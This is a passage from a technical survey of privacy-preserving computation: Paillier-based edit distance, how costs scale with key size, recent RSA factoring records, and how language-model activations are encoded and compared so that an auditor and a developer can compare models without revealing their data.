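The random order gives Bob partial protection. After the first few cells, Alice can see that some cell had evenly spaced costs, but she can't be sure which one. Ozdel and colleagues added the affine step because the early cells are the most exposed, but it leaves the ratio unchanged. Alice can also count how often each pattern occurs over the whole run, and these counts depend on both strings. If substitutions have many different costs, the ratio can take more values, so each cell may reveal more. The researchers did not test how much of a long string an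 attacker could recover.

Rane and Sun had already dealt with ties in 2010. They used a more general mask, of which Ozdel and colleagues' option 2 is a special case, and showed the key holder only the differences between masked costs, each with random noise added. The noise is too small to reverse the order of two unequal costs but large enough to make a tie look like a difference in either direction. This hides ties much better, though larger gaps between costs still tend to produce larger numbers. The method needs a second exchange for every cell, because the key holder finds only the position of the smallest cost and has to fetch its value separately.

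### Keeping masked costs below the modulus

Ozdel and colleagues do mention another limit of masking. A masked cost that exceeds n wraps around, so it can look smaller to Alice than it should.

With the toy key from the earlier worked example, where n = 35, the masked costs 56, 68 and 80 become 21, 33 and 10. Alice picks 10, and when Bob removes the mask he gets 4 instead of 2. Neither of them notices, and the error spreads to later cells. Option 2 can also produce a negative number if ρ1 is small, because it subtracts the other two costs. Unless δ1 is big enough to offset this, the negative number becomes a very large one modulo n.

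Bob therefore has to limit the size of his random numbers, which Ozdel and colleagues warn may weaken the security. With a 2048-bit modulus and costs below 1,000, he can still use two random 900-bit multipliers, which are too large to guess realistically. Alice's need to see the order of the costs is a deeper problem. If Bob added a separate random number from the full range to each cost, the masked costs would reveal nothing, but Alice could no longer tell which was smallest.

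### Other ways to compute a private edit distance

Garbled circuits hide the minimum without masks of this kind. Alice writes the calculation as a circuit of logic gates and picks two random keys for every wire, one for 0 and one for 1. For each gate, she encrypts the correct output key under each of the four pairs of input keys and shuffles the four ciphertexts. Bob gets the keys for his input bits by oblivious transfer. At each gate he can decrypt exactly one ciphertext, which gives him the key for the next wire but not the bit it stands for. Alice reveals what the output keys mean only at the end.

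Jha and colleagues applied this to edit distance in 2008. A single circuit for the whole table became too large, so they also split the computation into smaller circuits and found this method practical for strings of up to several hundred letters.

In *Privacy-Preserving Edit Distance Computation Using Secret-Sharing Two-Party Computation*, Vanegas, Cabarcas and Aranha (2023) returned to splitting the table into shares. They used newer comparison protocols and rearranged the algorithm to need fewer rounds of messages.

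A third approach uses encryption that also supports multiplication, so one party can compute even the minimum without help. Cheon, Kim and Lauter (2015), in *Homomorphic Computation of Edit Distance*, did this with somewhat homomorphic encryption, which allows a limited number of multiplications in a row. For strings of only eight letters, a batch of 682 comparisons took 4 hours and 50 minutes, or 25.4 seconds each. The paper's text gives 27.5 seconds per comparison, but its results list that figure as the key generation time. Legiest and colleagues repeat the 27.5-second figure in their comparison.

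Legiest and colleagues made this approach much faster with TFHE, a fully homomorphic scheme that can look up an encrypted number in a small table. Because neighbouring entries differ by at most 1, they store only the differences, which are always −1, 0 or 1. The minimum then depends on just 18 possible combinations of inputs, and one lookup finds it. The standard algorithm needs about 94 such operations per cell. They compared their method with the two interactive ones on DNA strings of 210 letters, using the same type of rented server:

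| Method | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled circuits | 2.7 seconds | 345.8 MB |
| Secret sharing | 103 seconds | 113.1 MB |
| Fully homomorphic encryption | 1,821 seconds | 1.4 MB |

The first two figures are for semi-honest parties on a fast local network. A version of secret sharing that is secure against malicious parties took 369 seconds and sent almost 15 GB.

Ozdel and colleagues chose Paillier partly because fully homomorphic encryption needed more computation, but that reason no longer holds for ordinary edit distance. At the 128-bit security level, their protocol took about 2 hours and 14 minutes for strings of 100 letters. The method of Legiest and colleagues took 5 minutes and 35 seconds for the same length, without exchanging messages during the computation or revealing masked costs. The Paillier protocol can handle arbitrary substitution costs, while the faster method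 counts every edit as 1. The two also ran on different machines, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain a 24-fold difference.

Gao, Palanikumar and colleagues (2025), in *SecurED*, sped up the comparison of long strings that are already similar. Two people's DNA is more than 99.5% identical, so the best path through the table stays close to the diagonal, and the parties can skip most of the cells. They first compute an upper limit on the distance, which determines how far from the diagonal they have to look. With garbled circuits or secret sharing for the remaining cells, comparing two sequences of 1,000 letters took a few seconds, 2 to 24 times faster than earlier methods. The Paillier protocol took about nine days for that length at the 128-bit level. The shortcut reveals the upper limit to both parties, but Gao and colleagues consider this a minor leak because the limit is closely related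 to the distance the parties learn anyway.

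## How the cost grows with key size, and which keys are still safe

Ozdel and colleagues timed their protocol with four sizes of Paillier key, so we can estimate how long it would take with longer strings and stronger keys. Factoring has become much easier since they published, so only the two largest keys, which make the protocol slow, still give real protection.

### The measured times

The researchers wrote the protocol in C++ and ran both Alice and Bob on one server with a 64-core processor. They gave each party ten random strings of the same length, drawn from a 52-letter alphabet, and compared each of Alice's strings with each of Bob's, so each time in the table is an average over 100 comparisons. The parameter κ sets the key size. The security levels follow guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

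| Length of each string | κ = 512 (56-bit security) | κ = 1024 (80-bit) | κ = 2048 (112-bit) | κ = 3072 (128-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 s | 4.49 s | 32.8 s | 108 s |
| 100 | 58.5 s | 402 s | 2,620 s | 8,040 s |
| 1,000 | 5,330 s | 36,600 s | 246,000 s | 780,000 s |
| Data sent at length 100 | 13 MB | 26.5 MB | 53.2 MB | 79.7 MB |

The longest time, about nine days, is less certain than the others because its standard deviation is almost four days. A hundred such runs in a row would take two and a half years, so the researchers presumably ran many at once. Sharing the processor may explain some of the variation.

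In real recordings, people who looked at a still image for 25 seconds produced scanpaths of about 23 letters, and comparing two of these took just under eight minutes at κ = 3072. People who watched 150-second videos produced scanpaths of more than 400 letters, and comparing two of these took about 37 hours.

### How time depends on length and key size

Making both strings ten times longer multiplies the number of cells to fill by 100. The measured times rise by a factor of 91 to 97 between lengths 100 and 1,000, so time is nearly proportional to the product of the two lengths.

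Very short strings take longer per cell. At κ = 3072, the average is 1.15 seconds per cell at length 8 and 0.80 seconds at length 100. The difference comes from the setup, in which Alice encrypts 52 substitution costs for each letter of her string. At length 8, this work is spread over only 64 cells. Separating setup time from cell time gives estimates of 0.05 to 0.06 seconds per encryption and just under 0.8 seconds per cell, so a cell takes about as long as 14 encryptions. Alice does a quarter of the work in each cell, about what three decryptions and one encryption should take.

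Key size matters more. Increasing κ from 512 to 3072, a factor of 6, makes the comparison at length 100 take 137 times as long. Since 6^2.75 is 138, time grows with roughly the 2.75th power of κ. The other lengths and the real recordings give powers between 2.66 and 2.88. For strings of lengths L_A and L_B, the two laws combine into

time ≈ 0.8 seconds × L_A × L_B × (κ / 3072)^2.75.

This matches all four times at length 100 to within 3%. It underestimates the time for very short strings and overestimates it by about a fifth for the longest recordings.

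### Where the power of 2.75 comes from

Most of the time in each cell is spent raising numbers to long exponents modulo n^2. The exponents are about as long as n, so doubling the key length doubles the number of multiplications. Each multiplication also takes more time because the numbers are twice as long.

School long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. Doubling the key length therefore quadruples the work for one multiplication and makes an exponentiation eight times slower, so the time grows as the cube of the key length. For long numbers, software uses faster methods such as Karatsuba's, which splits each number in half and needs three half-length products instead of four. Doubling the key length then makes an exponentiation six times slower, so the time grows as the key length to the power of about 2.58.

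The measurements fall between these two cases. The protocol became 6.9 times slower when κ doubled from 512 to 1024, and another 6.5 times slower when κ doubled again to 2048.

A real network would hide part of this growth, because its delay does not depend on key size. At 50 milliseconds per exchange, the delay for strings of 100 letters is more than eight times the computing time at κ = 512 but only 6% of it at κ = 3072. The total time would grow with about the 1.5th power of κ. A later design by Ozdel, Nader and colleagues (2026) does all decryption and comparison inside garbled circuits, so its costs will scale differently.

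### Addition gets slower more gradually than encryption

A protocol that mostly uses addition would be less sensitive to key size. In *LightPHE*, Serengil and Ozpinar (2024) timed the basic Paillier operations separately, averaging five runs of their own Python library on a laptop.

| Key size | Encryption | Decryption | Addition of two ciphertexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 bits | 0.0116 s | 0.0120 s | 0.019 ms |
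| 2048 bits | 0.0851 s | 0.0847 s | 0.060 ms |
| 3072 bits | 0.32 s (printed as 0.032 s) | 0.319 s | 0.136 ms |
| 7680 bits | 3.98 s | 4.00 s | 0.544 ms |

The printed encryption time at 3072 bits is shorter than the one at 2048 bits, so it is probably a misprint for 0.32 seconds, which would match the decryption time.

When the key grows from 1024 to 7680 bits, encryption becomes 342 times slower and addition 29 times slower. Encryption time therefore grows as about the 2.9th power of key size, and addition time as about the 1.7th power. Addition slows less because it involves no exponent that grows with the key. One encryption takes as long as about 610 additions at 1024 bits and about 7,300 at 7680 bits.

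Scalar multiplication by a short number slows down with key size at the same rate as addition, because it takes a fixed number of multiplications modulo n^2 (about 24 for a 16-bit weight). Suppose a developer encrypts 256 activations and an auditor computes their weighted sum with a linear probe that has 16-bit weights. By Serengil and Ozpinar's timings, with a 3072-bit key the encryption takes about 82 seconds and the weighted sum less than one second. With a 7680-bit key, the encryption takes 12 times as long, about 17 minutes, while the weighted sum takes only 4 times as long, about 3.5 seconds.

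The exponent of 2.75 therefore applies to the edit-distance protocol, which repeatedly encrypts, decrypts and masks values, and not to Paillier in general. For that protocol, it seems to hold beyond the key sizes that Ozdel and colleagues tried. With this exponent, going from 3072 to 7680 bits should multiply the time by 12.4, and Serengil and Ozpinar's decryption times grow by a factor of 12.6. Comparing two 100-letter strings with a 7680-bit key, which NIST rates at 192-bit security, would take about 28 hours.

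### What κ measures

Ozdel and colleagues describe the security parameter κ in two ways. They define it as the number of bits in each of the two primes when explaining the Paillier scheme, but as the bit length of the keys in their list of symbols and appendix. Two 3072-bit primes give a 6144-bit modulus, so the security levels in the table depend on which description is right.

The amount of data sent helps settle this. At length 100, Alice's 5,200 encrypted costs and the four ciphertexts exchanged for each cell add up to about 45,200 ciphertexts. Bob sends two-thirds of them, which matches the reported share.

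With a 3072-bit modulus, a ciphertext takes up 768 bytes, so 45,200 of them should take up 35 MB, but the reported figure is 79.7 MB. The program probably sends each ciphertext as decimal digits, with one byte per digit. Each ciphertext then has about 1,850 digits, and 45,200 ciphertexts come to 79.7 MB if a megabyte is 2^20 bytes. The same calculation gives 13.3, 26.6 and 53.2 MB for the smaller keys, almost exactly the reported amounts. A longer modulus is a less likely explanation, because even a 6144-bit modulus would give only 69 MB.

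Ozdel and colleagues also say that κ = 1024 lets them encrypt numbers up to 2^1024, which is true of a 1024-bit modulus. NIST's security levels also refer to modulus length. So κ is almost certainly the key size, and the levels in the table are correct. Sending the ciphertexts in binary would cut traffic by nearly 60%.

If κ were the length of each prime, the protocol would be more secure than the researchers claim. The four columns would have moduli of 1024, 2048, 4096 and 6144 bits. The first two would offer 80-bit and 112-bit security, and the other two between 128 and 192 bits. A 3072-bit modulus would correspond to κ = 1536, and a comparison at length 100 would take about 20 minutes instead of more than two hours.

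### Which keys an attacker can factor

A Paillier modulus is the same kind of number as the modulus in RSA, a widely used system for encryption and digital signatures. Records for factoring RSA moduli therefore apply directly to Paillier keys.

The record for factoring RSA numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu announced the factors of the 862-bit RSA-260 (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Weis factored the 896-bit RSA-896 sixteen days later, and Lu followed in November with the 895-bit RSA-270.

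Both men used GPUs, the chips that also train AI models. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis had Claude adapt existing factoring software to run on them, and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. The 829-bit record took about 2,700 core-years, or years of work by a single processor core. Emmanuel Thomé, one of the researchers behind that record, estimated in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that RSA-260 should take three times as much computation, or about 8,100 core-years. On GPUs, Lu needed about 13.5 GPU-years, according to the factoring-record website *Is RSA broken?* (2026).

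The underlying method is still the number field sieve, the fastest one known for ordinary computers. The number of steps it takes to factor n is roughly

exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3)).

The computation needed to break a key grows much faster with key size than the computation needed to use it. The next table scales Weis's 30 GPU-years by this formula. The formula ignores memory and communication between chips, so the results are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

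| Modulus | Work compared with RSA-896 | Estimated computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 250,000 times less | About one GPU-hour |
| 1024 bits | 30 times more | 900 GPU-years |
| 2048 bits | 3.5 × 10^10 times more | 10^12 GPU-years |
| 3072 bits | About 10^17 times more | 4 × 10^18 GPU-years |

A 512-bit key is useless. Researchers first factored a modulus of that length in 1999.

A 1024-bit key is unsafe in this setting even though nobody has publicly factored one. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs could do 900 GPU-years of work in a few days if the job divided up well, and the companies that own such clusters include the AI developers an auditor would deal with. Weis, for example, works at Anthropic and used idle GPUs to factor RSA-896 (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). If an auditor encrypted a secret probe under its own 1024-bit key and sent it to a developer,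 the developer could follow the protocol and still factor the modulus afterwards and read the probe.

The computation needed to break a key is also still falling. *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two results from November that reduce the computation needed to forge RSA signatures and to factor 1024-bit keys. Only the factoring method is directly useful against a Paillier key, because the key's owner does not sign anything. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports a 3.5-fold saving in computation. If that applies to factoring, 900 GPU-years becomes roughly 260.

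Ozdel and colleagues emphasised the low computing times they achieved at κ = 512 and κ = 1024, which are the two key sizes to avoid. Compared with 1024 bits, their protocol is 6.5 times slower at 2048 bits and 20 times slower at 3072 bits.

### How safe 2048-bit and 3072-bit keys are

At the start of December 2026, nobody had publicly factored a 2048-bit RSA modulus, and neither the GPU records nor a proof from Google in November makes doing so feasible. Google's AI system Cogentic proved, without relying on unproven assumptions, that a factoring algorithm's running time can grow at the same general rate as the number field sieve's. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, notes that the best previously proven algorithm, from 1992, was considerably slower. Engineers had long assumed the faster rate when choosing key sizes. Charles Guillemet of the security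 company Ledger, quoted in BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), said that the proof gives no faster attack and leaves the basis for the recommended key lengths unchanged.

A more serious reason for caution is that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, according to the companies' joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the algorithms. They said that the public faces no immediate threat and that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. But the companies are moving their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than planned. *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026) reports that three days before the statement, US agencies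 had referred to "some cryptography currently in use", also without naming an algorithm.

The weaknesses may or may not include factoring. Until the details are public, the estimates for 2048-bit and 3072-bit keys cover only the best published attack, and an unpublished one could be faster.

### Quantum computers and the 2030 and 2035 dates

A large quantum computer would break Paillier at any practical key size, because it could use Shor's algorithm to factor the modulus into p and q. Craig Gidney estimated in 2025 that fewer than a million noisy qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could factor a 2048-bit modulus. Existing machines are very far from this. According to *Is RSA broken?*, the largest number anyone has factored with Shor's algorithm on real hardware is 21.

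Longer keys add little protection against Shor's algorithm, because its main step is a modular exponentiation, the same operation Alice and Bob use. Going from 2048 to 3072 bits makes the number field sieve almost 4 million times slower, but it slows Shor's algorithm only about threefold, roughly as much as it slows Alice and Bob.

NIST's plans have changed accordingly. In older recommendations that Serengil and Ozpinar reproduce, 2048-bit keys were acceptable until 2030 and 3072-bit keys for longer. NIST's final transition report, published in October 2026, deprecates RSA at every key size after 2030 and disallows it after 2035. These rules cover US government systems and others that follow NIST standards. Paillier is not a NIST standard, so the dates do not formally apply to it, but a Paillier modulus is no harder to factor than an RSA modulus of the same length.

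Lattice-based schemes use different mathematics. Anthropic recently found a new quantum attack on some lattice problems, but CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of independent cryptographers, concluded that far smaller quantum computers would break existing systems such as RSA.

The two parties also have to consider how long their data must stay secret. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, points out that some encrypted data collected today could still do damage if decrypted a decade from now. In a two-party protocol, each party receives the other's ciphertexts anyway and can keep them, so changing to a stronger key later does not protect ciphertexts already sent.

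A 3072-bit key is a reasonable choice for comparing two model versions that will be obsolete in a few years. A 2048-bit key takes a third of the computing time but has a smaller security margin. An auditor that plans to reuse the same secret probe or reference activations into the late 2030s should not send them out under a Paillier key of any length.

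## Turning activations into integers that Paillier can encrypt

Paillier plaintexts are whole numbers from 0 to n − 1. The strings that Ozdel and colleagues compared use at most 49 different letters, and the costs their protocol adds up are small whole numbers. Activations are harder to encrypt because a layer of a large language model produces thousands of them for every token, most are fractions, and many are negative.

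Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving, Real-Time and Lossless Feature Matching*, faced three obstacles in comparing face-recognition vectors with Paillier. It accepts only integers, it cannot multiply two encrypted numbers, and it requires more computation as the number of values grows. Encoding converts fractions to integers, and packing reduces the computation by combining several values into one plaintext before encryption. The lack of multiplication matters less when one party has its own vector unencrypted, because scalar multiplication is then enough.

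### Fixed-point encoding

The two parties agree on a number of fractional bits, f. Each multiplies its activations by 2^f and rounds to the nearest whole number. If f = 4, the multiplier is 16, so 1.5 becomes 24 and 0.73 becomes 12, which decodes to 0.75. The rounding error is at most half of 1/2^f, or 1/32 in this example.

Negative numbers go at the top of the range, so −x becomes n − x. Whoever decodes the result treats anything above n/2 as negative. With the toy key from the worked example, where n = 35, −3 becomes 32. Adding 5 gives 37, which is 2 modulo 35. Doubling 32 gives 64, which is 29 modulo 35 and decodes to −6.

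Multiplication doubles the number of fractional bits. With f = 4, 1.5 and −0.75 become 24 and −12, and their product is −288, which has to be divided by 16^2 = 256 to give −1.125. An ordinary program would divide by 16 and round after each multiplication to get back to the original scale. The parties can't do this to Paillier ciphertexts without help from the key holder, so they keep the larger scale and the key holder divides once, after decryption. Anything they add to the product must have the same scale, so to add 2 they would encode it as 512 instead of 32.

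Some software gives every number its own scale and sends the scale's exponent with the ciphertext. An unencrypted exponent reveals roughly how large the activation is, so a common scale is safer.

### How large an inner product can get

Suppose the auditor computes the inner product of 4,096 encrypted activations with the weights of a linear probe, and the activations and weights are encoded as signed 16-bit integers. Each product is at most 2^30 in absolute value. There are 2^12 products, so their sum is at most 2^42 in absolute value, and a signed 44-bit integer can hold it.

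A 3072-bit modulus leaves about 3,000 bits unused. The auditor could multiply the result by another 200 or so 16-bit numbers before it wrapped around. The parties could also encode the activations with 32 bits instead of 16, which would make each rounding step 65,536 times smaller. This would not change the length of the ciphertexts or the auditor's work, which depends on the length of the weights.

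### What each ciphertext costs

With a 3072-bit key, a 16-bit activation becomes a 6,144-bit ciphertext, 384 times as long. A vector of 4,096 activations grows from 8 kilobytes to 3.1 megabytes, and one such encrypted vector for each of 1,000 prompts takes 3.1 gigabytes.

Encryption time depends heavily on the software and the machine. *SenseCrypt* (2025) reports 3,926 seconds for 10,000 values. At that rate, one vector of 4,096 activations would take 27 minutes. *BatchCrypt* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports 3,111 seconds for 900,000 values on a rented server with 16 virtual processors, or about 14 seconds for a vector of the same size.

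### Packing several activations into one plaintext

Most of each plaintext is unused, so the parties can divide it into slots and put one activation in each. With slots of four decimal digits, 17, 250 and 3 become the single number 0017 0250 0003, and 5, 100 and 40 become 0005 0100 0040. Adding the two gives 0022 0350 0043, which contains all three sums. Multiplying the first number by 3 gives 0051 0750 0009.

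Each slot needs room for the largest result, because any excess carries into the next slot and corrupts it without warning. Meng and Zhou use only the lower half of each slot's range, so a single addition cannot carry. With 16-bit activations in 24-bit slots, the parties can add up to 256 vectors. A 3072-bit modulus has room for 127 such slots, so 4,096 activations fit in 33 ciphertexts, or 25 kilobytes. That is about three times the size of the original data, compared with 384 times without packing. For comparison, *SenseCrypt* gives 333,324 bytes for one ciphertext in the lattice-based scheme CKKS, which has its own form of packing.

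Packing allows addition and multiplication by one common number, but slots can't be multiplied by different numbers, because scalar multiplication multiplies the whole plaintext. This is a problem for a linear probe, which has a different weight for each activation.

The developer can avoid this problem by packing across prompts. The first ciphertext holds the first activation for each of many prompts, the second holds the second activation for the same prompts, and so on. Every slot in a ciphertext then needs the same weight. The auditor computes the weighted sum as before, and each slot of the final plaintext contains the inner product for one prompt. The slots must be 44 bits long, so 69 prompts fit. The developer still sends 4,096 ciphertexts, but they cover 69 prompts instead of one.

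### Packing in federated learning

The best-known measurements of packing come from federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. Each encrypts the gradients it computes on its own data and sends them to a server, which adds them up. Zhang and colleagues tested this with nine clients in five data centres and three small models, the largest with 4 million weights. Without packing, encryption made a round of training for the largest model take 154 times as long and raised the traffic from 276 megabytes to 44 gigabytes.

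They then packed 100 gradients of 16 bits into each plaintext. They mapped the gradients to a symmetric range so that opposite values cancel. If −1 were mapped to −128 and 1 to 127, their sum would be −1 instead of 0. They also gave each value two sign bits, which show whether a sum has overflowed upwards or downwards.

Packing made training 23 to 93 times faster and reduced traffic by a factor of 66 to 101. Rounding to 16 bits barely affected an image classifier's accuracy, which was 74.04%, against 73.97% without rounding or encryption. Rounding to 8 bits lowered it to 71.47%. Zhang and colleagues could not pack values for a form of federated learning that multiplies encrypted matrices, because packed values cannot each be multiplied by a different number.

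Later work on federated learning has partly moved away from Paillier. *FLASHE* (2021) reports at most 6% more training time than without encryption, and no extra traffic. Its scheme is symmetric, so the same secret key encrypts and decrypts. This suits clients who share a key, but an auditor could not publish that key for a developer to use. *FedBit* (2025) packs values into ciphertexts of BFV, a lattice-based scheme.

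Paillier packing is still useful when size matters more than speed. *ZipPIR* (2026), a paper on private database lookups, compresses 14 to 26 lattice ciphertexts into one 768-byte Paillier ciphertext, though more slowly than a purely lattice-based method.

The parties can also encrypt fewer values. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) combines Paillier with the Johnson-Lindenstrauss transformation, which multiplies a long vector by a random matrix to get a much shorter one while roughly preserving distances. Reducing 4,096 activations to 256 would cut the number of encryptions by a factor of 16. The price is a random error of about 0.06 in the cosine similarity of two unrelated vectors. (Cosine similarity is the inner product divided by the lengths of both vectors, and is 1 when they point in the same direction.)

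### Outlier activations

A common scale has to cover the largest activation, and a few activations are very large in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 5,000 text samples through 27 versions of open models. The largest activations ranged from the hundreds to almost 700,000.

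The table compares the largest activation in one representative layer of each of four models with the median size of the activations for the same token. Activations can be larger in other parts of a model, and the largest anywhere in Qwen3.5-27B, for example, is about 1,850. The last column gives the median in rounding steps, using a 16-bit scale that just covers the largest activation in the table.

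| Model | Largest activation in the layer | Median for the same token | Median in 16-bit steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 167 | 0.225 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 5.00 | 12 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 696,320 | 31.2 | 1.5 |

For the last model, a typical activation would round to one or two steps, so most of the 16 bits would be wasted. With 8 bits, the median would round to zero for all four models.

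Chen and colleagues measured the rounding error at 8 bits for eight models by dividing the energy of the activations (the sum of their squares) by the energy of the error. In the best case, a small model with low peaks, the ratio was 29.1 decibels, so the error had about 1/800 of the activations' energy. For most of the others, the ratio was 10 to 14 decibels, so the error had between 1/25 and 1/10 of the energy. They also tried cutting off the top 0.1% of values so that the scale could fit the rest. The ratio then fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 decibels for most models, because the outliers contain nearly all the energy. But the smaller steps made the ordinary activations more accurate, and these may be what an auditor wants to compare.

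The peak activation also changes between model versions. In one series of models, it rose from 7,648 to 10,240 as training went from 5 to 20 trillion tokens. In Qwen2.5-32B, instruction tuning lowered it from 30,848 to 22,144. Parties choosing a scale for one version should therefore leave a margin for later ones. The developer must also record the activations in a format with enough range. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), some activations in Gemma 3 exceeded the limit of a common 16-bit floating-point format, about 65,500, and became infinities.

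The outliers are easy to find. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as occurring in a handful of coordinates at a single token position and hardly changing with the input. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found them mostly at the first token and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. Each party can leave out those tokens or coordinates before encrypting. This does not change the model, so it avoids the loss of performance that removing outliers from the model itself can cause.

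### What outliers and rounding do to a similarity score

One reason to leave out the outliers, even if the encoding has room for them, is that they can dominate cosine similarity. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) proves that a very large entry in the same position in two vectors pushes their cosine similarity towards 1. For example, if two vectors have 4,096 unrelated entries with a typical size of 1, setting the same entry in both to 1,000 raises their cosine similarity from about 0 to 0.996. The outlier also hides rounding errors. If every other entry in one of these vectors rounded to zero, the rounded vector would still have a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original.

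Researchers who compare models without encryption already correct for this. They often use linear CKA (centered kernel alignment), which scores the similarity of two sets of activations from 0 to 1. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) drops the five coordinates with the highest variance before computing CKA, and *LastOPD* (2026) repeats its calculation without the largest 1% of coordinates. In *LastOPD*, two models of the same lineage shared 93% of those coordinates, so two parties with closely related models would leave out nearly the same ones even if they chose separately.

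Once the outliers are gone, rounding has a small effect. If a step is a tenth of the typical activation, the rounded vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.9996 with the original. Vectors stay similar to the originals even with much coarser rounding. *SpectrumKV* (2026) rounded attention keys, which are activations that a language model stores for each token, to 4 bits. Their average similarity to the 16-bit originals was between 0.964 and 0.979 in three models, with a low of 0.933 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B.

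*From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) used linear CKA to compare a 16-bit model with lower-precision versions. The activations kept their structure at 8 and 4 bits but lost it at 2. Running a model at low precision is a harder test than encoding its activations for Paillier, because errors inside the model can build up from layer to layer, while the parties using Paillier round only once, after the network has finished.

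The scale has to suit both vectors. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) warns that vectors scaled to length 1 have tiny entries, so coarse formats can turn many of them into zero. For example, a probe of length 1 with 4,096 entries has a typical entry of 1/64 in magnitude. A 4-bit scale from −1 to 1 would round that to zero, along with everything else smaller than about 1/16.

An auditor usually wants a decision, such as whether a similarity score is above an agreed threshold. Rounding changes the decision only if it moves the score across the threshold. Xiao and Cao (2026), in *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?*, measured how often rounding changed comparisons between two distances, using text vectors rounded to two bits. Rounding reversed the answer 48.6% of the time when the distances differed by less than a quarter of the typical rounding error, but in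 none of 309 cases when they differed by more than five times that error. Rotating the vectors before rounding increased the share of wrong answers from 5.8% to 8.8%, even though it raised the correlation between rounded and exact distances from 0.75 to 0.91.

The developer and the auditor can therefore choose the precision by experiment before they encrypt anything. Each can compare two versions of its own model, with and without rounding, to see how much the score changes. If it changes too much for their intended threshold, they can use 32 bits per activation. This adds no overhead without packing. With packing, fewer activations fit in each ciphertext, but a linear comparison is still possible.

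## Which comparisons of activations and outputs need only addition

With Paillier, a party can multiply encrypted numbers by numbers it knows and add up the results. It can therefore compute any sum of products in which the auditor supplies one factor of each product and the developer supplies the other. Distances, cosine similarities, linear probes and linear CKA can all be written this way, some only after each party has prepared its own numbers, but generated text is harder to compare.

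The computing times given here are estimates, not measurements, and assume a 3072-bit key and one processor core. Serengil and Ozpinar's timings, with the misprint corrected, give 0.32 seconds for an encryption and about 3.3 milliseconds for scalar multiplication by a 16-bit number.

### Distances, cosines and probabilities

Suppose the auditor holds a vector x and the developer a vector y of the same length. The auditor encrypts the entries of x under its own key, and the developer uses scalar multiplication and addition to compute an encryption of the inner product. The squared distance between the vectors needs little more, because

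Σ(x_i − y_i)^2 = Σx_i^2 − 2Σx_i y_i + Σy_i^2.

Working alone, the auditor can compute the first sum and the developer can compute the last. Only the middle sum involves both vectors, and it is an inner product.

Cosine similarity also requires dividing by the lengths of the vectors, which Paillier can't do. *Encrypted Vector Similarity Computations Using Partially Homomorphic Encryption* (Serengil, 2025) avoids the division by scaling both vectors to length 1 in advance, so that their inner product equals the cosine. That paper is mainly about face recognition. *Bridging the Gap Between PHE and FHE* (2026) measures how long cosine similarity and squared distance take to compute for vectors of 128 entries, with only one vector encrypted.

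Probabilities allow a similar rearrangement. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a probability distribution q is from another distribution p, is

Σp_i ln p_i − Σp_i ln q_i.

The auditor computes the first sum and encrypts it along with each p_i. The developer takes the logarithms of its own probabilities and uses them as multipliers. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, comparing the two models' predictions at a single position takes 128,000 encryptions, or more than 11 hours. The parties can instead agree on 500 likely tokens and group the rest together. This takes under three minutes per position but misses any differences among the grouped tokens.

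A threshold test, such as whether a similarity is above 0.9, is not a sum of products. Usually the auditor can decrypt the score and compare it with the threshold. If the developer wants to reveal only whether the score passes, it can add a random number to the encrypted score before returning it. The auditor decrypts this masked score, and the two parties use a garbled circuit to remove the random number and compare the result with the threshold. This takes only one comparison, unlike the edit-distance protocol.

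Meng and Zhou made face matching much faster by encrypting less. They cut each vector into segments, multiply each segment by a random factor and a random sign, pack these random values into one plaintext, and encrypt only that plaintext with Paillier. Preparing a vector of 512 entries takes 0.59 milliseconds, and comparing two takes 0.30 milliseconds. But the resulting vector stays unencrypted, and all entries in a segment share the same factor, so the ratios between them remain visible. A developer that wants to hide its activations would probably reject this method.

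### Comparing generated text

The edit-distance protocol of Ozdel and colleagues should also work on a model's answers, since they are strings of tokens, but the size of the vocabulary makes it impractical. For an answer of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, Alice's list of substitution costs would contain 12.8 million ciphertexts, or about 10 GB, and Bob needs the list before he can fill the first cell of the edit-distance table. Ozdel and colleagues' C++ program encrypts about six times as fast as Serengil and Ozpinar's library, but would still need about eight days to encrypt the list. Filling the 10,000 cells would then take a little over two hours.

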